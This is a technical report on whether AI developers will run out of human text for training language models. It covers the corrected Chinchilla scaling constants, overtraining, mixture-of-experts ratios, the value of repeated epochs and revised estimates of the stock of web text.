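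A shortage of text would also increase the compute needed to run a model after training, because the compute per generated token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At 100 times the compute, the text-limited model in the table has 16 trillion parameters, while the model with unlimited text has 1.6 trillion. The text-limited model would need about ten times as much compute to run and would still be worse. Developers would also again have to split enormous models across machines, a problem the blogger of April 2022 had hoped they could avoid.

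Developers have instead been training smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal amount, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. For the same compute, training on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter takes 2.2 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with this much overtraining, developers would use all the available text about a year earlier, in 2027 rather than 2028.

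I don't think this reply is as strong as it first seems. Developers chose to overtrain while text was plentiful, and they can stop if it becomes scarce. With the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, a developer could train a model of 750 billion parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That would take more than ten times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter version and no extra text. Overtraining makes the shortage arrive sooner, but developers can cut back on it before they have to undertrain.

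Paying people to write more text looks expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Even at $200 billion, that is about $2,300 per million tokens. Training a 160-billion-parameter model on a million tokens costs about $5, at the compute price implied by Nardo's $12 million estimate for PaLM. Paying for general text would make little sense until models were hundreds of times larger, when training on a token would cost nearly as much as paying someone to write it.

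Text written by AI models is far cheaper than text written by people. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. In 2024, they judged the evidence on training with such text to be mixed. Such training had worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the result. In ordinary prose, training models repeatedly on their own output could make later output more uniform and less realistic.

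They also point to better training methods, which by one estimate reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that reduction comes from learning more from the same text, though nobody knows how much. Overall, they expected that public human text could not sustain growth beyond the 2020s, but thought developers would probably get past the shortage. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%.

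## Whether the rule demanded as much text as was thought

Nostalgebraist's post and Nardo's forecast both relied on DeepMind's parametric fit, which gave higher estimates of the text needed than DeepMind's other two methods. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI showed that DeepMind had fitted the formula badly. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected one implies about 20. The correction cut the estimated text needed for a large training run by half or more, but it moved the forecast dates by only a few months.

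### Rebuilding the data from a chart

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's list of losses, so they took them from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot on the chart is a training run. Its position shows the model's size and compute, and its colour shows the loss. They converted the chart to a format that stores these positions and colours as numbers, then matched each colour to the chart's colour scale. The scale has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, set aside five whose models were trained on very little text for their size, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

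| Constant | As printed in the paper | Before rounding | Corrected | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (loss of a perfect predictor) | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A (size) | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α (size exponent) | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B (text) | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β (text exponent) | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

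Changes in β and E largely offset the fivefold change in B in the predictions for DeepMind's own runs. For a run with 100 billion tokens, E plus the text term comes to 2.00 with the unrounded constants and 2.01 with the corrected ones. At 10 trillion tokens, far beyond any of those runs, the sums are 1.77 and 1.85. A bad fit could therefore look acceptable on the data and still give wrong predictions when forecasters extrapolated it.

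### An early stop and a rounded exponent

DeepMind found the constants with an optimiser, a program that adjusts them step by step to reduce the error and stops when further steps hardly help. The team mistakenly averaged the errors from all the runs instead of adding them up. With more than 400 runs, averaging made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed this after Epoch AI published the first version of its study.

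The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported such precise results. To measure their uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues had refitted the formula to many random samples of their runs. Each refit stopped almost where it began, so the answers hardly varied, and the range for the model-size exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of the exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the results of DeepMind's other two methods.

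The second mistake was in the printed formula, where Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28. With 100 billion tokens of text, the rounding makes the text term 13% too high, at 0.34 instead of 0.30. That 0.04 error is nearly as large as the improvement that DeepMind's formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise constants in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's source file.

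Rounding caused most of the poor fit to the data. On log-likelihood, the measure of fit that Besiroglu and colleagues used (higher is better), the printed constants score 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the corrected ones 880. But the early stop did more than rounding to inflate the estimate of how much text was needed, as a worked example shows.

### One budget worked through

Suppose a developer has 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Gopher's compute. The formula for the best number of tokens, from DeepMind's parametric fit, is

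D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where b and G come from the fitted constants. With the printed constants, b is 0.548 and G is 1.34, which gives 14.3 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, b is 0.487 and G is 0.12, which gives 5.3 trillion. The table is original arithmetic from the published constants. For the training-curve and fixed-budget methods, it adjusts the nearest entries in DeepMind's own tables to this budget.

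| Basis | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric fit, as printed | 117 billion | 14.3 trillion | 122 |
| Parametric fit, before rounding | 148 billion | 11.2 trillion | 76 |
| Fixed budgets | 256 billion | 6.5 trillion | 25 |
| Training curves | 281 billion | 5.9 trillion | 21 |
| Parametric fit, corrected | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 17 |

Undoing the rounding lowers the estimated requirement by about 3 trillion tokens, and letting the optimiser finish lowers it by another 6 trillion. The figure of 70 tokens per parameter is approximate because the ratio in the faulty fit rises with compute, from 59 at Gopher's budget to 76 at the budget considered here. In the corrected fit, the ratio falls slightly, from 18 to 17.

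DeepMind's researchers seem to have used the unrounded constants. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the paper's appendix lists 12.0 trillion tokens under the parametric fit. The unrounded formula gives 13.7 trillion and the printed one 23 trillion, so a reader who used the printed formula could get a token count nearly twice the one in the paper's table.

For Gopher's compute, the original paper's parametric fit gave an optimal model size much smaller than Chinchilla's. The corrected fit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

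One weakness of the correction is that it depends on leaving out five runs. With those runs included, Besiroglu and colleagues reported a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, but the constants they list for that fit imply a ratio of about 6 at Gopher's budget and give 25.6 only at budgets around 30,000 times smaller. Czech and colleagues got similar exponents when they refitted 217 of DeepMind's smaller runs to check their software, probably because they kept the same five. The estimate of B in the fit with all 245 runs is very uncertain, with a standard error five times the estimate. DeepMind's other methods support about 20 tokens per parameter, so leaving the five runs out seems reasonable. Including them would in any case reduce the need for text further.

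### Nardo's forecast with the corrected ratio

In a summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues list other work that relied on DeepMind's fitted values, including some of Epoch AI's own research, and warn that many of the results may need revision. The correction also nearly halves the estimated gain from more text. With unlimited text, a model of Chinchilla's size would have a loss 0.075 lower than Chinchilla's, rather than 0.142 lower as under the old constants.

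The effect on dates is much smaller. Nardo had projected the growth of N × D, and DeepMind's rule then gave the number of tokens. With a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so N × D is D²/20 and

log D = ½ × (V + log 20)

where V is the base-10 logarithm of N × D. Nardo's trend is V = 0.834T + 18.4, with T in years since the start of 2018. Substituting it gives

log D = 0.417T + 9.851

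The assumed stock of 3.2 trillion tokens has a base-10 logarithm of 12.505. D reaches that value at T = 6.37, or May 2024, five months after Nardo's date of December 2023. The next table repeats this calculation for each version of the rule.

| Version of the rule | Tokens per parameter at the limit | Date when D reaches 3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric fit, as printed | 94 | July 2023 |
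| Parametric fit, before rounding | 62 | October 2023 |
| Nardo's version | 42 | December 2023 |
| Fixed ratio | 20 | May 2024 |
| Parametric fit, corrected | 18 | June 2024 |

Nardo's version implies a ratio of 42 because it uses the exponents 0.46 and 0.54, which DeepMind had also rounded. By luck, this rounding offset part of the error in the fit.

All five dates fall within a year because compute was growing so quickly. At a fixed budget, the best number of tokens grows with the square root of the ratio, so a ratio twice as high calls for only 1.41 times as much text. The need for text also grows with the square root of compute. An error in the ratio therefore shifts the date by the time compute takes to grow by the same factor:

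shift in years = log k / log c

Here k is the factor by which the ratio is wrong, and c is the factor by which compute grows each year. Nardo's ratio was 2.1 times too high and compute was growing 6.8-fold a year, so the shift is 0.39 years. The table applies the formula to other errors and growth rates.

| Error in the ratio | Compute grows 6.8× a year (Nardo) | 5× a year (Epoch AI, 2026) | 2.3× a year (largest systems, 2022) |
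|---|---|---|---|
| 42 instead of 20 | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 70 instead of 20 | 8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 200 instead of 20 | 14 months | 17 months | 33 months |

The dates would be much more sensitive to the ratio of tokens to parameters if compute grew slowly. If compute doubled only every 20 months, mistaking 20 tokens per parameter for 70 would move the date by three years. The forecast therefore depended more on the growth rate of compute than on the exact ratio.

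An error in the stock of text shifts the date twice as far as an equal error in the ratio, because using twice as much text takes four times as much compute. Even so, both shifts are modest. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) reports that website owners had placed many more restrictions on the programs that collect text. In the most heavily used high-quality web sources, the share of restricted tokens rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. If developers lost a third of their usable text and compute grew fivefold a year, the shortage would arrive about six months earlier.

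### Later tests of the ratio

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how wrong DeepMind's parameter counts could be without changing the rule. They already knew that the published counts differed from those implied by the listed model designs by 7% on average. They deliberately distorted the counts in four ways, refitted the formula after each change, and estimated the uncertainty from 4,000 random resamples of the data.

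Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changed the best ratio of text to parameters but left it constant as compute grew. Adding random noise mostly made the estimate less certain. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a larger effect. Shifts of up to 40 million (the smallest model has about 42 million parameters) produced values of the size exponent α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near its corrected value, the text needed would then grow somewhere between C^0.35 and C^0.57, where C is compute. Exaggerating or compressing the differences between small and large models caused a similar problem.

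Kaplan and colleagues made an additive error when they left the embedding table out of their parameter counts. DeepMind's known discrepancies are much smaller, and Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers could still rely on the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Their study is good evidence that counting errors did not produce this ratio, but it uses only DeepMind's runs, so it cannot show whether the ratio suits other text or newer models.

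Czech and colleagues tested the fixed-budget method by generating artificial losses from formulas with known answers and checking whether the fitted parabolas recovered them. The method worked perfectly when the size and text exponents were equal and the tested models were centred on the best size. It gave wrong answers when the centre was away from the best size, especially when it drifted as compute increased, because drift also changes the estimated exponents. In the worst combination they tried, with very unequal exponents, the method overestimated the number of tokens by 35%.

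Czech and colleagues found signs of both off-centre and drifting samples in the published charts for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's first language model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter. If Meta chose that amount from its own fit, which overestimated the best number of tokens by 60%, the best split of the same compute was probably nearer 650 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter. After Czech and colleagues removed the off-centre samples and the compute budgets with badly shaped curves, the two fitting methods nearly agreed.

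The wasted compute would have cost only about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. If compute grew fivefold a year, overestimating the tokens needed by 60% would make the forecast date of a shortage about seven months too early.

Both DeepMind's parametric fit and Meta's fixed-budget fit therefore overstated how much text was needed. Better text may also reduce the need. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality training text. The early forecasts were mainly about high-quality text, so a rule fitted to mixed web text may have exaggerated how much high-quality text developers would need.

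### Why developers train on more text than the rule recommends

The Chinchilla rule leaves out the cost of running the finished model, and a model with many users may process far more tokens after training than during it. Developers therefore often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues added this cost to the scaling law in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). They later trained 47 models to validate their formula, but the first version of the paper had no training experiments of its own and, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, used DeepMind's faulty constants. The calculation is easy to redo with the corrected ones. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if users send and receive S tokens over the model's lifetime, total compute is

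6ND + 2NS

The developer wants to reach a chosen loss for the smallest total. The best split then satisfies

α × A/N^α = (1 + S/(3D)) × β × B/D^β

With no users, S is zero and this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. As S grows, the size term must grow relative to the text term, which means a smaller model and more text. When S is three times D, running the model takes as much compute as training it.

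The next table gives original calculations for a developer who wants to match the loss of the best model that could be trained with Gopher's compute. The last column compares the total compute for training and running a model with the total for the compute-optimal model.

| Tokens processed for users | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
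| None | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 0% |
| 1 trillion | 57 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 3.7 trillion | 109 | 29% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 625 | 61% |

These amounts of use are realistic. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, although that total covers several models. For a model with so many users, the incentive to train on more text easily outweighs the reduction in text from correcting the formula.

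The last row is the least reliable because its ratio is so far from 20. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) notes that scaling studies usually focused on compute-optimal models, but developers often train past that point to make models cheaper to run. Its experiments with 104 models suggest that loss remains predictable past that point. But Videau and colleagues found that DeepMind's formula was off by several percent for models trained on far too much text for their size.

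Czech and colleagues observe that developers deliberately train small and medium-sized models on extra text but often keep the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal split. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 214 tokens per parameter, and the 405-billion-parameter version on 37.

The formula for errors in the ratio also applies to this practice. If compute grows fivefold a year, training at five times the best ratio of tokens to parameters makes text run short one year earlier, which matches the estimate from Villalobos and colleagues.

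### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepMind's rule describes dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. It therefore has far fewer active parameters, the ones used for a given token, than total parameters. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so the formula becomes C ≈ 6 × N_active × D.

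A single ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore ambiguous. The table uses the sizes and token counts that developers have published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these figures for their leading models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 37 |
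| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are close to the Chinchilla ratio when measured by total parameters, but they were trained on at least 20 times as much text as the ratio implies for their active parameters. Neither comparison shows whether their developers balanced model size and text well, because DeepMind fitted the rule only to dense models.

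*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks was highest near 20 tokens per total parameter and fell above and below that ratio. The best ratio also depended on the task and on how many experts the model used for each token. Tasks that rely on memorised facts benefited from more parameters and fewer tokens per parameter, so the ratio with the lowest loss may not be best for every use.

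*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) varied the sparsity of the models, meaning how small a share of the network is active for each token. At each of five compute budgets, greater sparsity reduced the loss, raised the best total number of parameters and lowered the best number of active ones. Under the compute formula, halving the number of active parameters at a fixed budget doubles the number of training tokens.

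Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the best ratio is 20 tokens per total parameter, as in the reasoning study, and that one parameter in 20 is active. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the best choice is then a model with 1.3 trillion total parameters, trained on 26 trillion tokens. A dense model at the Chinchilla ratio would need 5.8 trillion tokens, and even DeepMind's faulty formula, as printed, gave only 14 trillion for the same compute. The ratio for reasoning tasks may not hold at that scale, but DeepSeek-V3 is in line with the estimate. It has one active parameter in 18, and DeepSeek trained it on about 4.5 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule gives for a dense model with the same compute.

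## Whether text could be reused, and how much there was

The 2022 forecasts did not account for training on the same text more than once, and estimated the supply of good text at 3 to 20 trillion tokens. Later experiments found that training on the same text a few times works nearly as well as training on new text. Epoch AI also raised its estimate of the usable supply about thirtyfold. Training sets reached the sizes forecast for 2024 almost on schedule, but by then developers had found far more text to train on.

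### Why repetition looked dangerous

Hoffmann and colleagues said their scaling results held across datasets only if a model was trained for no more than one epoch. Chinchilla itself was trained on some of its web text and Wikipedia more than once. Going by the shares in the training mix, about 130 billion of its tokens (9%) were repeats. Nobody trained a version without the repeats, so their effect is unknown.

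Two months after the Chinchilla paper, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gave developers a reason to worry about reusing text. The researchers trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of these tokens were new and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. A sample of 1 billion tokens would appear ten times, for example, and a sample of 10 million tokens would appear 1,000 times.

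Repeating a sample a few times or a very large number of times did little harm, and the worst results came in between. When a model with 800 million parameters saw a sample of 100 million tokens 100 times, it predicted new text no better than a normal model about half its size. The damage peaked when the model had almost memorised the sample, and Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorising it took up much of the model's capacity.

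Repeating training data did the most damage to models' ability to copy text. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency of repetition, models predicted ordinary text about as well as models 1.15 times smaller. On a copying test that repeated one paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times, they did only as well as models three times smaller.

Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated these results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted serious harm from as few as two passes over the repeated part. They warned that models like GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM might be overfitting Wikipedia and books. But their prediction was for training on only 100 billion tokens, and they expected less harm in longer runs.

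The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of repeating a whole dataset. A model can memorise 100 million tokens far more easily than 100 billion, and a developer short of text would normally repeat all of it a few times rather than a thousandth of it a hundred times.

### How the value of a repeated token falls

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of C4 web text. To test reuse, they repeated all the available text in every run and shuffled it after each epoch.

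In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the number of training tokens but cut the amount of distinct text, so models with less text made more passes, or epochs, over it. The loss of their largest model, which had 8.7 billion parameters, was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. They also tested a 4.2-billion-parameter model on 19 language tasks and found no significant difference in scores up to about four epochs.

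In another set of experiments, they fixed the distinct text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. Under DeepMind's rule, a model trained on 100 million tokens should have about 7 million parameters and train for one epoch. The lowest loss came with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 epochs, and was less than half that model's loss. A single pass therefore leaves a lot unlearned, but reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times as much compute.

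To summarise the results in a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If a model makes r extra passes over U distinct tokens, adding up the value of all the passes gives

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

D′ is the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text, and R* is a constant that sets how slowly the value of text falls with repetition. D′ replaces D in DeepMind's formula for the loss, and surplus parameters are treated in the same way. R* came out at about 15, which makes each epoch worth about 7% less than the one before. The figures in the table were calculated from the formula for this report.

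| Epochs | Total value, in epochs of new text | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Repetition raises the limit set by the supply of text but does not remove it. By this formula, training on the same text for any number of epochs is worth no more than training once on 16 times as much distinct text.

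Even four epochs on the same text would have pushed back the dates forecast in 2022. At 20 tokens per parameter, Nardo's stock of 3.2 trillion tokens would have lasted until autumn 2025 instead of May 2024. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that datasets would double every 15.8 months. A developer who needed only a quarter as much distinct text would therefore have reached the limit on high-quality text two doublings later, in early 2027 instead of mid-2024.

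Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half of the English text with Python code did not lower the average score on the language tasks. They concluded that a developer could double a dataset by adding code, train on the mixture four times, and expect results as good as those from eight times the original amount of distinct text.

### When repetition does harm

Under the formula, extra epochs can stop helping but never do harm, whereas in the experiments too many epochs made the loss rise. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs where this happened out of their fit, and expected that better regularisation (methods that discourage a model from memorising its training text) could prevent it.

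Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting instead. In their simplest version, a repeated token counts as fully as a new one in the text term of DeepMind's formula, but the loss also rises by

P × r × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The damage therefore grows with the number of extra epochs and the size of the model, and shrinks as the distinct text grows. This formula fitted the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published better than their own formula did. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut P by about 70%, so much of the damage comes from the training method and not from repetition as such.

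Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, comparing each run on repeated text with a run of the same length on new text. Their main experiments covered models with 23 to 361 million parameters, up to 16 epochs, and 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one, close to what Muennighoff's formula predicts.

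Later epochs lost value faster than the formula allows. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones, on average, once the number of epochs reached about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

At 20 training tokens per parameter, this is about 5.5 epochs, while Muennighoff's formula gives 25. The extra loss depended on almost the same quantity as in Lovelace's penalty, r × N/U. For a fixed model and training length at 20 tokens per parameter, increasing the epochs from four to eight multiplies the extra loss by about five, and increasing them from four to sixteen multiplies it by about 25. On these results, four epochs still seem to add little loss, unlike sixteen. Chai and Xiong used the same regularisation throughout, so stronger weight decay might have raised their numbers.

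Larger models also reached their lowest loss after fewer passes, or epochs, over a fixed collection of text. The best number was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and about 4 for one with 2 billion. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tuned the training method for each size, with 16 epochs best at 300 million parameters and 8 at 1.4 billion. But Chai and Xiong found that the best number barely changed if the text grew in proportion to the model. A developer whose supply of text keeps growing can therefore keep making four or five passes, but once the supply stops growing, larger models gain less from repetition.

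The arrangement of the repeats matters too. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the loss rose when they repeated one portion of the text several times before moving to the next, and when they concentrated the repeats on a small part of the text, as Hernandez and colleagues had done. More predictable kinds of text lost their value sooner. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) also reports that the effect of repeating high-quality text depends strongly on its subject.

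### Getting more from the same text

Some newer methods do much better than plain repetition. Kim and colleagues projected that combining strong weight decay with averaging the outputs of several models would cut the text needed fivefold. Running several models for every query takes more computation, so they also trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate eight models combined, which kept 83% of the improvement. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, they got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

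Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used even less text. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text, raising and then lowering the learning rate every two epochs. They saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before, and combined the predictions of the best copies. After a total of 960 epochs, the combined predictions were as good as those an ordinary training set-up would have produced with 12.9 times as much text.

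The 960 epochs behind that gain used about 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, enough under DeepMind's rule to train a 3-billion-parameter model on nearly 60 billion tokens. Mandal and colleagues got the benefit of about 1.3 billion tokens from 100 million, which is useful only to a developer who has spare compute and no more text.

Smaller gains can come more cheaply. Xu and colleagues estimate that their added hidden-token task was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

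Switching to a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden throughout a passage, may also help. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models overtook ordinary ones when distinct text was scarce and training ran for many epochs. In one comparison, both kinds made roughly 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model performed better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with enough regularisation. Developers may therefore be able to get the benefit without switching to diffusion models.

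These savings delay a shortage by less than their size suggests, because datasets were growing quickly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that they were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, Kim's fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by just under two years, if it held for the largest models.

### From 3 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

The early forecasts also underestimated how much usable text there was. Villalobos and colleagues revised their 2022 forecast in June 2024, counting tokens instead of words and assuming 0.8 English words per token. The table converts their earlier estimates to tokens at that rate. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

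| Estimate | What it counts | Tokens (trillions) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgebraist, 2022 | All public text | 3.2 | |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text | 11 | 6 to 21 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Common Crawl | 120 | 56 to 355 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | All text | 930 | 86 to 89,000 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
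| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Usable public text, allowing for repetition | 300 | 100 to 1,000 |

The estimate for Common Crawl hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but the researchers changed their view of how much of the web a developer could use, and how many times.

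The 2024 version of "Will We Run Out of Data?" estimated the amount of text on the indexed web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it combines the full range of each input, and some of the ranges are lopsided.

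Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models noticeably worse. The middle of that range leaves roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens. They then adjusted for repetition, which Muennighoff and colleagues' work suggested could multiply the effective amount of text by 3 to 15. They lowered the top of that range to 5 because a 15-fold gain would need an impractical number of epochs. The middle of the adjusted range brings the total to about 400 trillion, the figure in the paper's forecast, though they give "around 300 trillion" in the online summary.

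Chai and Xiong's measurements support the low end of Epoch AI's range for how much repetition adds. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones at 5.5 epochs, the text is worth a little over three times its size. Using that figure instead of the middle of the range would make the forecast date only about two months earlier.

In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues explain why their projected date for running out of high-quality text moved from 2024 to 2028. Their 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion tokens included only about as much web text as curated text. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections. Because the web is much larger, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five.

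The new estimate of the stock is about 30 times the old one. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year take 3.9 years to grow thirtyfold, which accounts for the whole delay. The forecast remained sensitive to growth in demand.

The 2024 forecast treats the usable part of the public web as a single stock, instead of giving separate dates for high-quality text and text of all kinds as before. It gives an 80% chance that developers will start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers trained their largest models on 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the date would be 2025. Meta came close to that ratio with the smallest Llama 3 model, but Villalobos and colleagues noted that developers overtrain their largest models much less.

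Villalobos and colleagues also checked how much developers would gain from private text, which Nardo had expected to give some companies a lead. They estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They thought developers were unlikely to use it all, because doing so would violate users' privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and competing companies each control only part of it.

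### What developers have trained on since

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 2.4 times the 15 trillion Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. This increase matches the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues had estimated. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 did not follow that trend and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens each.

These totals include text that models wrote. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of Qwen3's training tokens, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Moonshot had a model rephrase some of its source text so that Kimi K2 could learn from the same material again without exact repetition. Neither company said what share of its total was generated or how many of the tokens were distinct.

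Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it used at most that much human-written text, or about a third of the 100 trillion distinct usable tokens that Epoch AI's estimate implies. By 2025, no model with published figures had come close to using all the public text.

### What happened on the predicted dates

Nardo's date of December 2023 passed without a visible shortage of text. Within four months, the software company Databricks released DBRX, an open model reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens, almost four times as much text as nostalgebraist had thought existed.

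The 2022 forecast from Villalobos and colleagues was more accurate than its reputation suggests. It projected that the largest datasets would reach 9 trillion words in about mid-2024. DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens (9.6 trillion words), came out in March 2024, and Llama 3 followed in April, so the forecast of demand was right to within a few months. The forecast was wrong that there would be no more good text beyond that point. The latest date in its interval, September 2025, has also passed.

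Curated text did run short, however. By the 2022 estimate, all books, scientific papers and public code came to at most about 9 trillion tokens, so Llama 3's dataset of 15 trillion could not have consisted entirely of such text, even if Meta had obtained all of it. Wikipedia is an extreme case, since DeepMind's copy held about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of 15 trillion. Developers had been repeating Wikipedia since GPT-3, but no reasonable number of epochs could have made it a large part of a modern training set. They filled the gap with filtered web pages, and later with generated text.

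### Is text or compute the scarcer input?

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that AI developers had so far met no major limit except the supply of chips. They suggested using spending to test whether data had become the bottleneck. The leading laboratories were spending far more on compute than on data, and this should reverse if data became the main limit.

Since then, some researchers have begun to call data the tighter limit. In December 2025, The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* featured Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper and by then a leader of pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) for Google's Gemini 3. The episode, subtitled "What Comes After 'Infinite Data'", was about a field that can no longer treat text as unlimited. In May 2026, Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University wrote that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck",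 but they meant high-quality data and said in the same passage that raw text is abundant. Kim and colleagues based their work on a similar comparison, with web text growing 3% a year and pre-training compute growing fourfold.

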